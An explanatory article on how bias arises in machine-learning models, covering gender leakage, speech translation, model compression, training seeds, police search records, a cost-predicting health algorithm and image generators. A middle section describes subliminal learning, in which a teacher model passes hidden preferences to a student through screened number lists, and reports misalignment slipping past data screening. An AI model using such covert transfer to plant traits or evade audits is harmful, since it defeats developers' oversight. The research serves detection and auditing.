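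In another test, they hid a cue in balanced COCO photographs by setting one pixel to a fixed value. They did this more often for men than for women in photographs with a sink, and the other way round in photographs without one. The model learned to use the pixel, since its accuracy was 71% to 75% on test photographs with the cue and about 55% on those without. DPA rose as the cue became more lopsided, but leakage amplification stayed at zero, so an attacker can miss a hidden bias as well as exaggerate one.

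DPA also has weaknesses. It was one of the two measures that gave 0.50 for the captions with skewed verbs, and it can indicate bias where most people would see none. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires a quarter of each, the data are unbiased by Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure but biased by DPA, because the numbers in the four categories differ. Tokas and colleagues therefore recommend the older, directional measure for hiring data.

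Balancing can look much more successful when researchers measure something other than leakage. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text, by comparing how strongly it associated 8,000 ImageNet pictures with "man" and with "woman". Balanced training data reduced the average difference, and the data the model saw last had the most effect, even when they made up only 10% of training. Leakage is still possible when the average difference is near zero, because an attacker can use differences between individual pictures that cancel out in the average.

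## The same training data with different models

Changing the loss function altered the gap between men and women in face matching even when the training photographs stayed the same. Research on speech translation has traced biased choices to particular parts of a model.

### Choosing the speaker's gender

An English speaker who says "I have become a student" does not reveal their gender. An Italian translator has to choose one, because "become" is *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. Programs that translate written text usually use the masculine form or follow a stereotype. A program that translates speech also has the speaker's voice, which often gives a clue.

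*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of speech translation model, the Transformer and the Conformer, which other researchers had trained on the same public corpus, MuST-C. One Transformer handles Spanish, French and Italian, while each language has its own Conformer. Conti and colleagues tested the models on recordings of people talking about themselves. They counted a word only if the model wrote either the correct form or the same word in the other gender, which left between 309 and 453 words per model and language.

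In MuST-C, masculine forms made up 68% to 72% of the occurrences of these words on average. The table shows how often each model chose the right gender, in per cent.

| Model | Speakers | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Women | 80.6 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Transformer | Men | 91.4 | 91.9 | 94.4 |
| Conformer | Women | 39.2 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| Conformer | Men | 76.7 | 72.5 | 75.8 |

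In Spanish, the difference in accuracy between men and women was 11 percentage points for the Transformer and 38 for the Conformer.

When the Transformer wrote a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one in training in 173 of 197 cases. The model was therefore not always choosing the more common form of a word, which is one simple way a skewed corpus could bias a model. The feminine form was more common for only 46 of the 440 Spanish words, so a model that always chose the more common form would have written 46 feminine forms instead of 197.

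The less accurate Conformer also wrote rarer forms, which made up 116 of its 138 feminine forms in Spanish. The masculine form is more common for nearly every word, so most of the feminine forms any model writes will be the rarer ones. Writing rarer forms therefore does not explain why the Transformer was better at recognising women. The skew may still have affected the models. Conti and colleagues think they learned a general preference for masculine forms rather than a separate preference for each word.

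The Transformer is multilingual and each Conformer is monolingual, so they shared a corpus but not identical training sets. The Transformer's higher accuracy could come from the additional translations in its training set, its design, or both.

### The decoder's default and the speaker's voice

Both kinds of model have two main parts. An encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses these to write the translation one piece at a time, taking into account what it has already written. To find out what the decoder would write without hearing anyone, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros. They then measured

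masculine preference = p(masculine form) / (p(masculine form) + p(feminine form)),

where p is the probability the decoder gives to each form.

Without the sound, the Transformer's decoder had an average masculine preference of 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the language, which is higher than the masculine share in the corpus. The Conformers' decoders averaged about 0.64, slightly below that share. The Transformer was better at recognising women despite its stronger masculine default, but an auditor who examined only the decoders would have expected it to be worse.

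The Transformer did better because the speaker's voice often overrode its decoder's default preference. In one example, the decoder alone gave *diventato* a preference of 0.85, but the complete model, which also used the woman's voice, gave *diventata* 0.99. In Spanish, the decoder alone had favoured the masculine in 145 of the 197 cases where the complete Transformer wrote a feminine form, compared with 66 of 138 for the Conformer. Across all the words, the Conformers' final preferences also correlated more strongly with their decoders' preferences (0.62 to 0.65) than the Transformer's did (0.38 to 0.47).

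Conti and colleagues then hid small parts of the sound to see which ones affected the choice of gender. Hiding between 1% and 20% of the most influential parts reversed the choice in 37% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the most influential word for the Transformer was "I" 36% to 46% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for the Conformers. "I" has no gender in English, but it links the word being translated to the speaker, whose voice contains cues to gender. The most useful frequencies were those that distinguish vowels, not those that determine pitch, so lowering the pitch of a woman's voice might not prevent the model from detecting her gender.

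In Spanish, hiding sound reversed 61% of the Transformer's feminine choices but only 19% of its masculine ones. We would expect this if the model returns to a masculine default when it loses the evidence from the voice. However, in more than half of all cases the choice never changed, and these tests cannot explain those cases.

The Transformer's smaller error gap thus relies on group dependence, much as Model 2 in the nursing example needed the group variable to predict accurately. Conti and colleagues do not recommend that translation programs guess gender from voices, because this could misgender people whose voices don't fit expectations. A program could instead use neutral wording or follow the user's stated preference.

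### Compressing a model

Researchers can change a model's size while keeping its training data identical. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, did this with networks that judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. During training, they removed between 30% and 99% of each network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They trained 30 networks at each level of removal to reduce the influence of chance.

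Removing 95% of the network's weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the share of non-blond men whom the network misclassified as blond rose by 49.5% in relative terms, compared with 6.3% for non-blond women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs, while blond women made up 14%. Sara Hooker later drew on findings like these in her essay on why bias is not only a data problem.

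Relative increases can look large when the original rate is small. The next table converts them into error rates, in per cent.

| Error | Men, full network | Men, 95% removed | Women, full network | Women, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a non-blond person blond | 0.93 | 1.39 | 4.12 | 4.38 |
| Missing a blond person | 62.65 | 67.92 | 19.09 | 26.78 |

Both gaps between men and women became slightly smaller in percentage points. The full network already missed most blond men, so its error rate for them had less room to rise. The age gap widened, with overall error rising from 5.2% to 6.2% for people labelled young and from 5.7% to 7.8% for everyone else. Compression changed the distribution of errors across groups without any change in the data, but whether it amplified bias depends on the groups and the measure.

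Developers often compress language models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantised versions of 10 models. They quantised the models after training, so each version had the same training data as its original.

Many individual answers switched between biased and unbiased when the model's weights were stored in fewer bits, even when the overall bias score showed no significant change. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers switched, as did 21% on a test of longer conversations. Answers switched most often when the original model was uncertain, since a small rounding error can reverse a close choice. Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

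An overall score can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while biased answers about men rose by 7%. The paper also reports a wider range within one model, from −14.1% to +18.6%, but its detailed results show that the two extremes came from models of different sizes.

Hua and colleagues found no consistent direction in the changes. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, though it could reduce toxic language. A developer who has tested only the original model therefore has little basis for assuming that a compressed version will treat groups the same way.

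### Training the same model again

Even two models with the same design, size and data can differ, because training involves random choices. A number called the seed determines these choices, which include the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small network 50 times on the same US census data to predict income. They measured the error gap between men and women by averaging the differences in their true positive and false positive rates. This gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance changed much less. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples. When the order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed, the variation fell sharply.

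The examples a model saw most recently had the most influence, and its predictions were least stable for under-represented groups. Ganesh and colleagues could raise or lower a group's accuracy by choosing the order of the examples for a single pass through the data, with little effect on overall performance. Counting the examples in a dataset can't detect this difference, because the counts are the same in any order.

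Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar effect in speech recognition. They further trained an existing speech model on the same 460 hours of recordings in six runs, starting from identical weights but using different seeds. On new recordings similar to the training data, the runs' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the first test did worst. A developer who chose a version by the usual test, on recordings similar to the training data, could therefore have picked the worst one for other speakers.

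The seed also affected groups differently. On another test collection, the word error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. Most studies report only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test recordings, and for one run that interval was just 1.76 points wide. To compare groups, Ginjala and colleagues used

normalised gap = (highest group error rate − lowest group error rate) / overall error rate.

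They also varied how coarsely the model summarised the sound before transcribing it. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three levels of coarseness, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnic gap and coarseness for 8.3%. But coarseness accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

The choice of seed mattered less with more training data. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed produced more variation than coarseness in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only 6. The added recordings were also more varied, so quantity may not be the only reason. The estimates are rough because they come from six runs. Still, Ginjala and colleagues suggest that two systems trained once each on 460 hours should differ by more than 0.30 in the normalised ethnic gap before anyone treats the difference as more than chance.

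In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how behaviour develops during training, instead of only examining and repairing finished models. They warn that a pattern found in one model may not appear in another trained with a different seed.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these experiments, an inspector could at least see that the data contained men and women, or speakers from several ethnic groups. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which the data contain no visible sign of what the model learns.

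In the experiment, researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student, usually a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names owls when asked for its favourite animal.

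*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an example in which the teacher preferred cats. A student trained on that teacher's numbers named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named cats in 2.9%. The student's preference must have come from some difference between the two teachers' numbers, because training on numbers alone did not create it.

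That difference is hard to detect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. A more powerful classifier might do better, but someone reading the lists would have almost no chance of telling them apart.

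The effect also varies greatly. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it with animals and found it stronger with politicians. One student model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models with the standard method.

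### Why the base model and training method matter

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a short calculation that helps to explain why a shared base model matters. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model. Training gives the teacher its preference by moving its weights a distance ε in a direction d, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + εd. If training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ, the change in the squared distance between student and teacher is

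‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d).

When δ points partly in the direction d and is small enough, this is negative, and the student ends up closer to the teacher. Moving towards the teacher can also move the student towards the teacher's preference, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. In a model with different starting weights, the same direction could have a completely different effect. The calculation applies to teachers that acquired their preference through training. A teacher that was only instructed to have the preference has the same weights as the base model, so its effect on the student needs another explanation.

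*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer when the teacher and student have different base models, but concludes that the effect is strongest when they share one.

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained students on the same set of about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. One student could adjust all its weights during training, and it named cats 3% of the time, about as often as an untrained model. They trained another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that needs fewer computing resources and restricts each change to a few directions. With the tightest restriction, the student named cats 87% of the time. They report each student at the training speed that gave the strongest effect, so both figures are best cases.

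Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when LoRA is too restrictive or not restrictive enough. Feng and colleagues showed that the effect disappeared under very restrictive LoRA because the same training speed was used for every level of restriction. With a suitable speed for each level, the most restricted students had the strongest preferences. A student that could adjust all its weights also acquired the preference when trained on 500,000 lists, so the effect does not require LoRA.

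Nief and colleagues also found that whether the preference appears can depend on the wording around a question. They trained a student model from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an introduction that called the student ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same introduction, but in only 0.9% when the introduction called it Qwen. An auditor who tested the student only with the Qwen introduction would have missed the preference.

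### What this means for inspecting data

The same lists gave 3% with one training method and 87% with another, so inspecting the lists alone could not have predicted the student's preference. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of data written by AI models also consider how developers will use the data. It would help an auditor to know which model wrote the data, whether the student has the same base model, and how the student will learn from the data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

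Most of the preferences in these experiments were not about social groups. A model's preference for cats is not bias in the sense used for the medical and face-recognition models, and lists of random numbers cannot misrepresent a population. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about the limits of inspecting data than about how models come to treat people differently.

Newer work does involve social groups. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that text filtered to remove any mention of a group could still strengthen a model's stereotypes about gender, race, religion or class. Mathematics problems had no such effect, and transfer was weaker between different families of models. Hatami and colleagues studied models that handle both pictures and text. They tested preferences for animals and for faces with features such as beards or headwear,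 which can be proxies for sex or religion. Both kinds of preference could transfer to student models trained only on pictures of geometric shapes and lists of numbers. The largest effect, for an animal, was about 10 percentage points. Hatami and colleagues recommend testing students after training, because checking the data may not be enough.

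## Skewed records in policing and health care

Nobody could have spotted the hidden preferences in the subliminal learning experiments by reading the lists of numbers, but the problem with police records is much better known. Officers decide whom to search, and if they search one group more readily than another, the records reflect that. A model trained on these records can be biased against that group or in its favor, depending on what the model learns to predict.

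### Three models from the same searches

The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth make this argument in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Police learn whether someone is carrying contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, only if they search that person. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a college sees grades only for the students it admits. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A decision-maker who discriminates therefore affects which people have a recorded outcome, even if every recorded outcome is correct.

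In an invented example, two groups, W and B, are the same size. Before deciding whether to search someone, officers estimate the chance that the person has contraband. The estimates are accurate, so 30% of people with an estimate of 0.3 have contraband. In both groups the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the true rate in each is 50%. Officers search people in W if the estimate is above 0.6 and people in B if it is above 0.4. This discriminates against B, because officers search someone with an estimate of 0.5 only if that person is in B.

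The police files contain each person's group, whether officers searched them, and what any search found. They do not contain the officers' estimates. A model that knows only a person's group can do no better than predict an average for the group, but there are three averages it could learn. If officers search everyone above a threshold t, then

share of searches that find contraband = (1 + t)/2,

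share of people searched = 1 − t,

share of people found with contraband = (1 − t²)/2.

The last of these is the product of the other two. It treats everyone whom officers did not search as innocent.

| What the model predicts | Group W | Group B | Group rated riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people searched | 80% | 70% | W |
| Whether officers search the person | 40% | 60% | B |
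| Contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | 32% | 42% | B |
| True rate of contraband | 50% | 50% | Neither |

The model trained only on people searched rates B, the group officers discriminated against, as less risky than W. In W, officers searched only people with estimates above 0.6, and those estimates average 0.8. In B, they also searched people with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, who are less likely to be carrying anything and bring the average down to 0.7. A department that used this model to choose whom to search would search people in W first.

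A model that predicts the officers' decisions reproduces their double standard. Counting unsearched people as innocent also makes B look worse, because officers made fewer searches in W and so missed more of its contraband. Crime statistics have a similar problem, since they mostly cover offences that the police learned of. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people.

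Two of the models are more accurate about B than about W. The model trained on people who were searched overestimates the rate by 30 percentage points for W and 20 for B. The model that counts unsearched people as innocent underestimates it by 18 points for W and 8 for B. If officers discriminated so heavily that they searched everyone in B, both models would be exactly right about B.

The department would not discover these errors by holding back some of its searches for evaluation. Among people searched, the rates really are 80% and 70%, so the first model would appear to have no error gap. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) warn in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that tests on data drawn from the same sample cannot reveal this kind of fault. Searching a random sample of people would reveal it, but would raise its own legal and ethical problems.

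### When the bias reverses

Rambachan and Roth prove a more general result. In their model, officers search a person when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

Y is 1 if the person has contraband, X is what the files record about them, and U is what the officer notices but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. R is 1 for members of the group discriminated against and 0 for everyone else. The left side is the officer's estimate, c is the usual threshold, and τ is how much the officer lowers the threshold for that group. In the example above, c is 0.6 and τ is 0.2.

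As τ increases, a model trained on people who were searched gives that group lower or unchanged predictions for every value of X. Its predictions for everyone else do not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They conclude that if such a model is unfair to Black people when trained on searches by discriminating officers, it would be even more unfair if trained on searches by impartial ones.

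The theorem compares more discrimination with less, and does not determine which group will have the higher score. In the example, impartial officers would have produced a prediction of 80% for both groups, and discrimination lowered it to 70% for B. If the estimates for W had instead ranged evenly from 0 to 0.7, searches in W would find contraband 65% of the time, and the model would rate B as riskier. Discrimination would still have lowered B's prediction from 80% to 70%.

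Reversal depends on three conditions:

- The outcome is known only for people whom the decision-maker selected.
- The decision-maker discriminates by applying a different threshold to one group.
- The decision-maker uses information that the files leave out.

The last condition matters because, if the files included the officers' estimates, the model could learn that an estimate of 0.7 means a 70% chance in either group, and a lower threshold for B would not change this. Random errors in the officers' estimates do not prevent reversal, under a fairly mild assumption about how the errors are distributed. But Rambachan and Roth warn that the result could differ if officers relied on stereotypes or judged one group less accurately than the other.

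They also assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If officers planted evidence on more than a third of the innocent people they searched in B, the recorded rate for B would rise above 80%, and the model would rate B as riskier than W.

If the group variable is removed and no other feature reveals group, the model in the example would predict 74% for everyone and have no output gap. If other features partly reveal group, more discrimination can move the gap in either direction, depending on whether the additional people searched resemble typical members of B or of W. If the features reveal group completely, reversal happens just as it does with the group variable included. Strong proxies would then help B, although they did the most harm when Ceccon and colleagues falsified one group's labels.

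The same reasoning applies to hiring, where discrimination produces fewer records instead of more. Suppose a manager hires applicants from group W if their chance of doing well is above 0.4, but requires a chance above 0.6 from group B. Of the people hired, 80% from B and 70% from W do well, so a model trained on employees' performance favours B. Conversely, if managers lower the threshold for a group to help it, a model trained on performance may rate that group lower.

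A model that reverses discrimination can still be a bad one. In this example it overestimates applicants from B by 30 points, and the error would grow if the manager were more prejudiced. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm does better with a model that reverses the prejudice in its training data until that prejudice passes a certain level, after which it does better with a model that copies it.

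Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They used searches of Black and white people and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. They then deleted the results of the searches that had seemed least likely to find contraband, with a different cut-off for each race. Each version of the data kept the results of half the searches, but the share of those searches that were of Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

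As the simulated discrimination increased, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets put more there. The simulation adds discrimination to searches that officers had already chosen to make, so it does not show whether a model trained on the original records would favour Black New Yorkers.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

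Doctors' decisions affect medical records in a similar way. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that predicted complications of pneumonia and recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, which made them look low-risk. In a better-known case, Black patients looked healthier than they were because they had received less care.

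Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, who received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

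The model used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

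The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The discrepancy in illness arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system.

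Different measures of this model therefore give very different results. The error gap is almost zero if the outcome is cost, but large if the outcome is illness. The output gap slightly favours Black patients, whose average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients automatically identified. But they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active illnesses compared with 1.2, and the difference in scores was too small to reflect this. An auditor who looked only at the outputs could have missed the difference in illness and concluded that the model gave Black patients extra help.

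To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
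|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might therefore still prefer to predict cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It works mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost is a poor guide to who would benefit.

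The study's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, based on a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the original model placed in the top 3% and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off. They stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The result shows how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients equally at the margin. A new model could not be expected to match it, because the calculation relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be.

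Doctors corrected only a little of the bias when they made the final decisions. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

### Why more records from Black patients would not have helped

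Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* distinguishes faults in the data from a skewed proxy like this one, and notes that collecting more data can correct bias if the data are the problem. This model already predicted Black patients' costs well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illness costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient and $1,500 in a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives the same score, $6,000, to a white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four. Adding a million more Black patients with the same cost pattern to the training data would not change those scores.

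The manufacturer's data support this explanation. After the researchers contacted it, the company repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then trained a model to predict a combination of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

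*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method meant to tell in advance whether a developer should collect more data or change the target. AEquity trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many examples the network needs to learn each group. If two groups with the same label need very different numbers of examples, the label may cover different kinds of patients.

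They tried the method on 1,024 patients from the care-management case, balanced by race. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the two racial groups differed by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.4 in the estimated number of examples. When the label was chronic illness, the difference was not statistically significant. Balancing the groups had therefore not removed the problem with using cost as the label. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed with every label, but least with illness.

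More data did help in another of their tests. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.69 for white patients and 0.64 for Black patients. With a training set built with AEquity's guidance, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.69. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot identify the cause of a bias, so a developer would still need to know how doctors and insurers produced the records.

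The original dataset may have been an accurate record of spending, but it had label bias when used as a record of who needed care, because costs understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing the data's labels. But it makes at least as much sense to call the problem a mistake in the model's design, since the diagnoses needed for the new labels were already in the hospital's records and someone had chosen to predict cost instead.

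### What has happened since 2019

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, telling the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Optum, which is part of UnitedHealth, made the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019). Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include their improvements in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction came from a trial on the manufacturer's data, so it does not show that hospitals received a corrected model.

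In May 2024, the US government published a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Section 92.210 of the rule bars health care organisations from discriminating in their use of "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the section does not cover tools for billing, scheduling or managing buildings. A model that selects patients for extra care is probably covered, even if it predicts costs. In June 2026, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed provisions that a court had struck down, and § 92.210 was not among them.

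Much of the medical debate has been about whether models should use race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more institutions and medical specialties are giving up tools that use a patient's race. Removing race would not have helped with the care-management model, which never used it. Adding race would probably have changed little, because the model's predictions already matched both groups' costs.

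Removing race from a model can make it worse when the flawed data is an input rather than the target. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults, 69.1% of them Black. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 74% higher odds of cancer, but a reported family history barely helped predict Black participants' risk. One likely reason is that Black participants' family histories were less complete. They were more likely to say they did not know their family history and less likely to report a relative with the disease, even though they had a slightly higher rate of it themselves.

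A model that did not include race gave family history the same weight for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight differ between the groups, the share of Black people in the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall accuracy barely improved, from an AUC of 0.606 to 0.613. Zink and colleagues caution that adding race may not help if a model is trained to predict a biased label.

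A buyer therefore needs to know what a model predicts as well as which inputs it uses. An accuracy test may not reveal a poorly chosen target, because developers often test a model against the outcome they trained it to predict. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health-risk models, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for this problem. An evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes and one forbidden outcome, which the model should not be predicting, then measures how well the model's scores predict each. The model passes only if there is strong statistical evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In a trial on university admissions, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but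 not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the test may have had too little data.

Coston did not apply the test to care management, but a hospital could try it with high cost as the forbidden outcome and worsening illness as the acceptable one. This might be difficult because illness and cost are closely related. The hospital would also need a trustworthy measure of illness, and diagnoses can be incomplete for patients who rarely see a doctor.

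Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist urges health system leaders to review models before using them and to demand transparency from vendors, and provides a checklist and sample contract clauses to help. A hospital that had asked what the care-management model predicted would have learned that the model predicted cost, but the hospital would still have had to compare patients' health to find out how much that mattered.

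## Comparing an image generator with its training images

Researchers check whether a model has added bias of its own by comparing its outputs with its training data, but this comparison can mislead them even if they measure both. A clear example involves Stable Diffusion, a family of programs that generate pictures from a written description, or prompt. Its developers trained the early versions on captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection gathered from the web.

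In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the link between gender and occupation in its training images. For each of 62 occupations, they wrote four prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "A portrait photo of an engineer", and generated 500 images from each prompt. They also searched the training captions for each occupation's name and randomly selected 500 matching images per occupation.

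Their measure is simpler than leakage and needs no attacker. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Each term is a distance from an even split, so a positive result means the generated images are more lopsided than the training images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the result averaged 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts.

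### Captions that mention gender

In an example from Seshadri and colleagues, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The training images are 25 points from an even split and the generated images are 40 points from it, so amplification is 15 points. But many training captions mention the engineer's gender, which the prompts never do. Women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and in 10% of the rest. The generated images show no amplification when compared only with training images whose captions don't mention gender.

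A generator learns which pictures go with which words, so the natural baseline for a prompt that leaves out gender is the training pictures whose captions also leave it out. The choice matters because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. Dropping the captions that mention gender would remove 68% of the women but only 30% of the men, so women's share would fall to about 9%. One prompt produced female mechanics 1.6% of the time, so amplification for that prompt would fall from 16 percentage points to about 7, with no change to the model or its pictures.

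The engineer figures are simpler than the paper's detailed results, in which women made up 20.6% of the training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of version 1.4's images. If the baseline were 10%, the amplification would still be at least 7 percentage points.

### Correcting the comparison

When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions that mention gender, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. The remaining captions differed from the prompts in other ways. Captions containing "president" described the heads of companies, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, while the prompts produced images of national leaders, often American. The researchers therefore used a language model to score how similar each caption was to the prompt, and kept the 500 closest captions for each occupation.

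The table shows average amplification for version 1.4, in percentage points.

| Training images used | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt | "Smiling" prompt | "At work" prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Captions similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
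| Similar captions without gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

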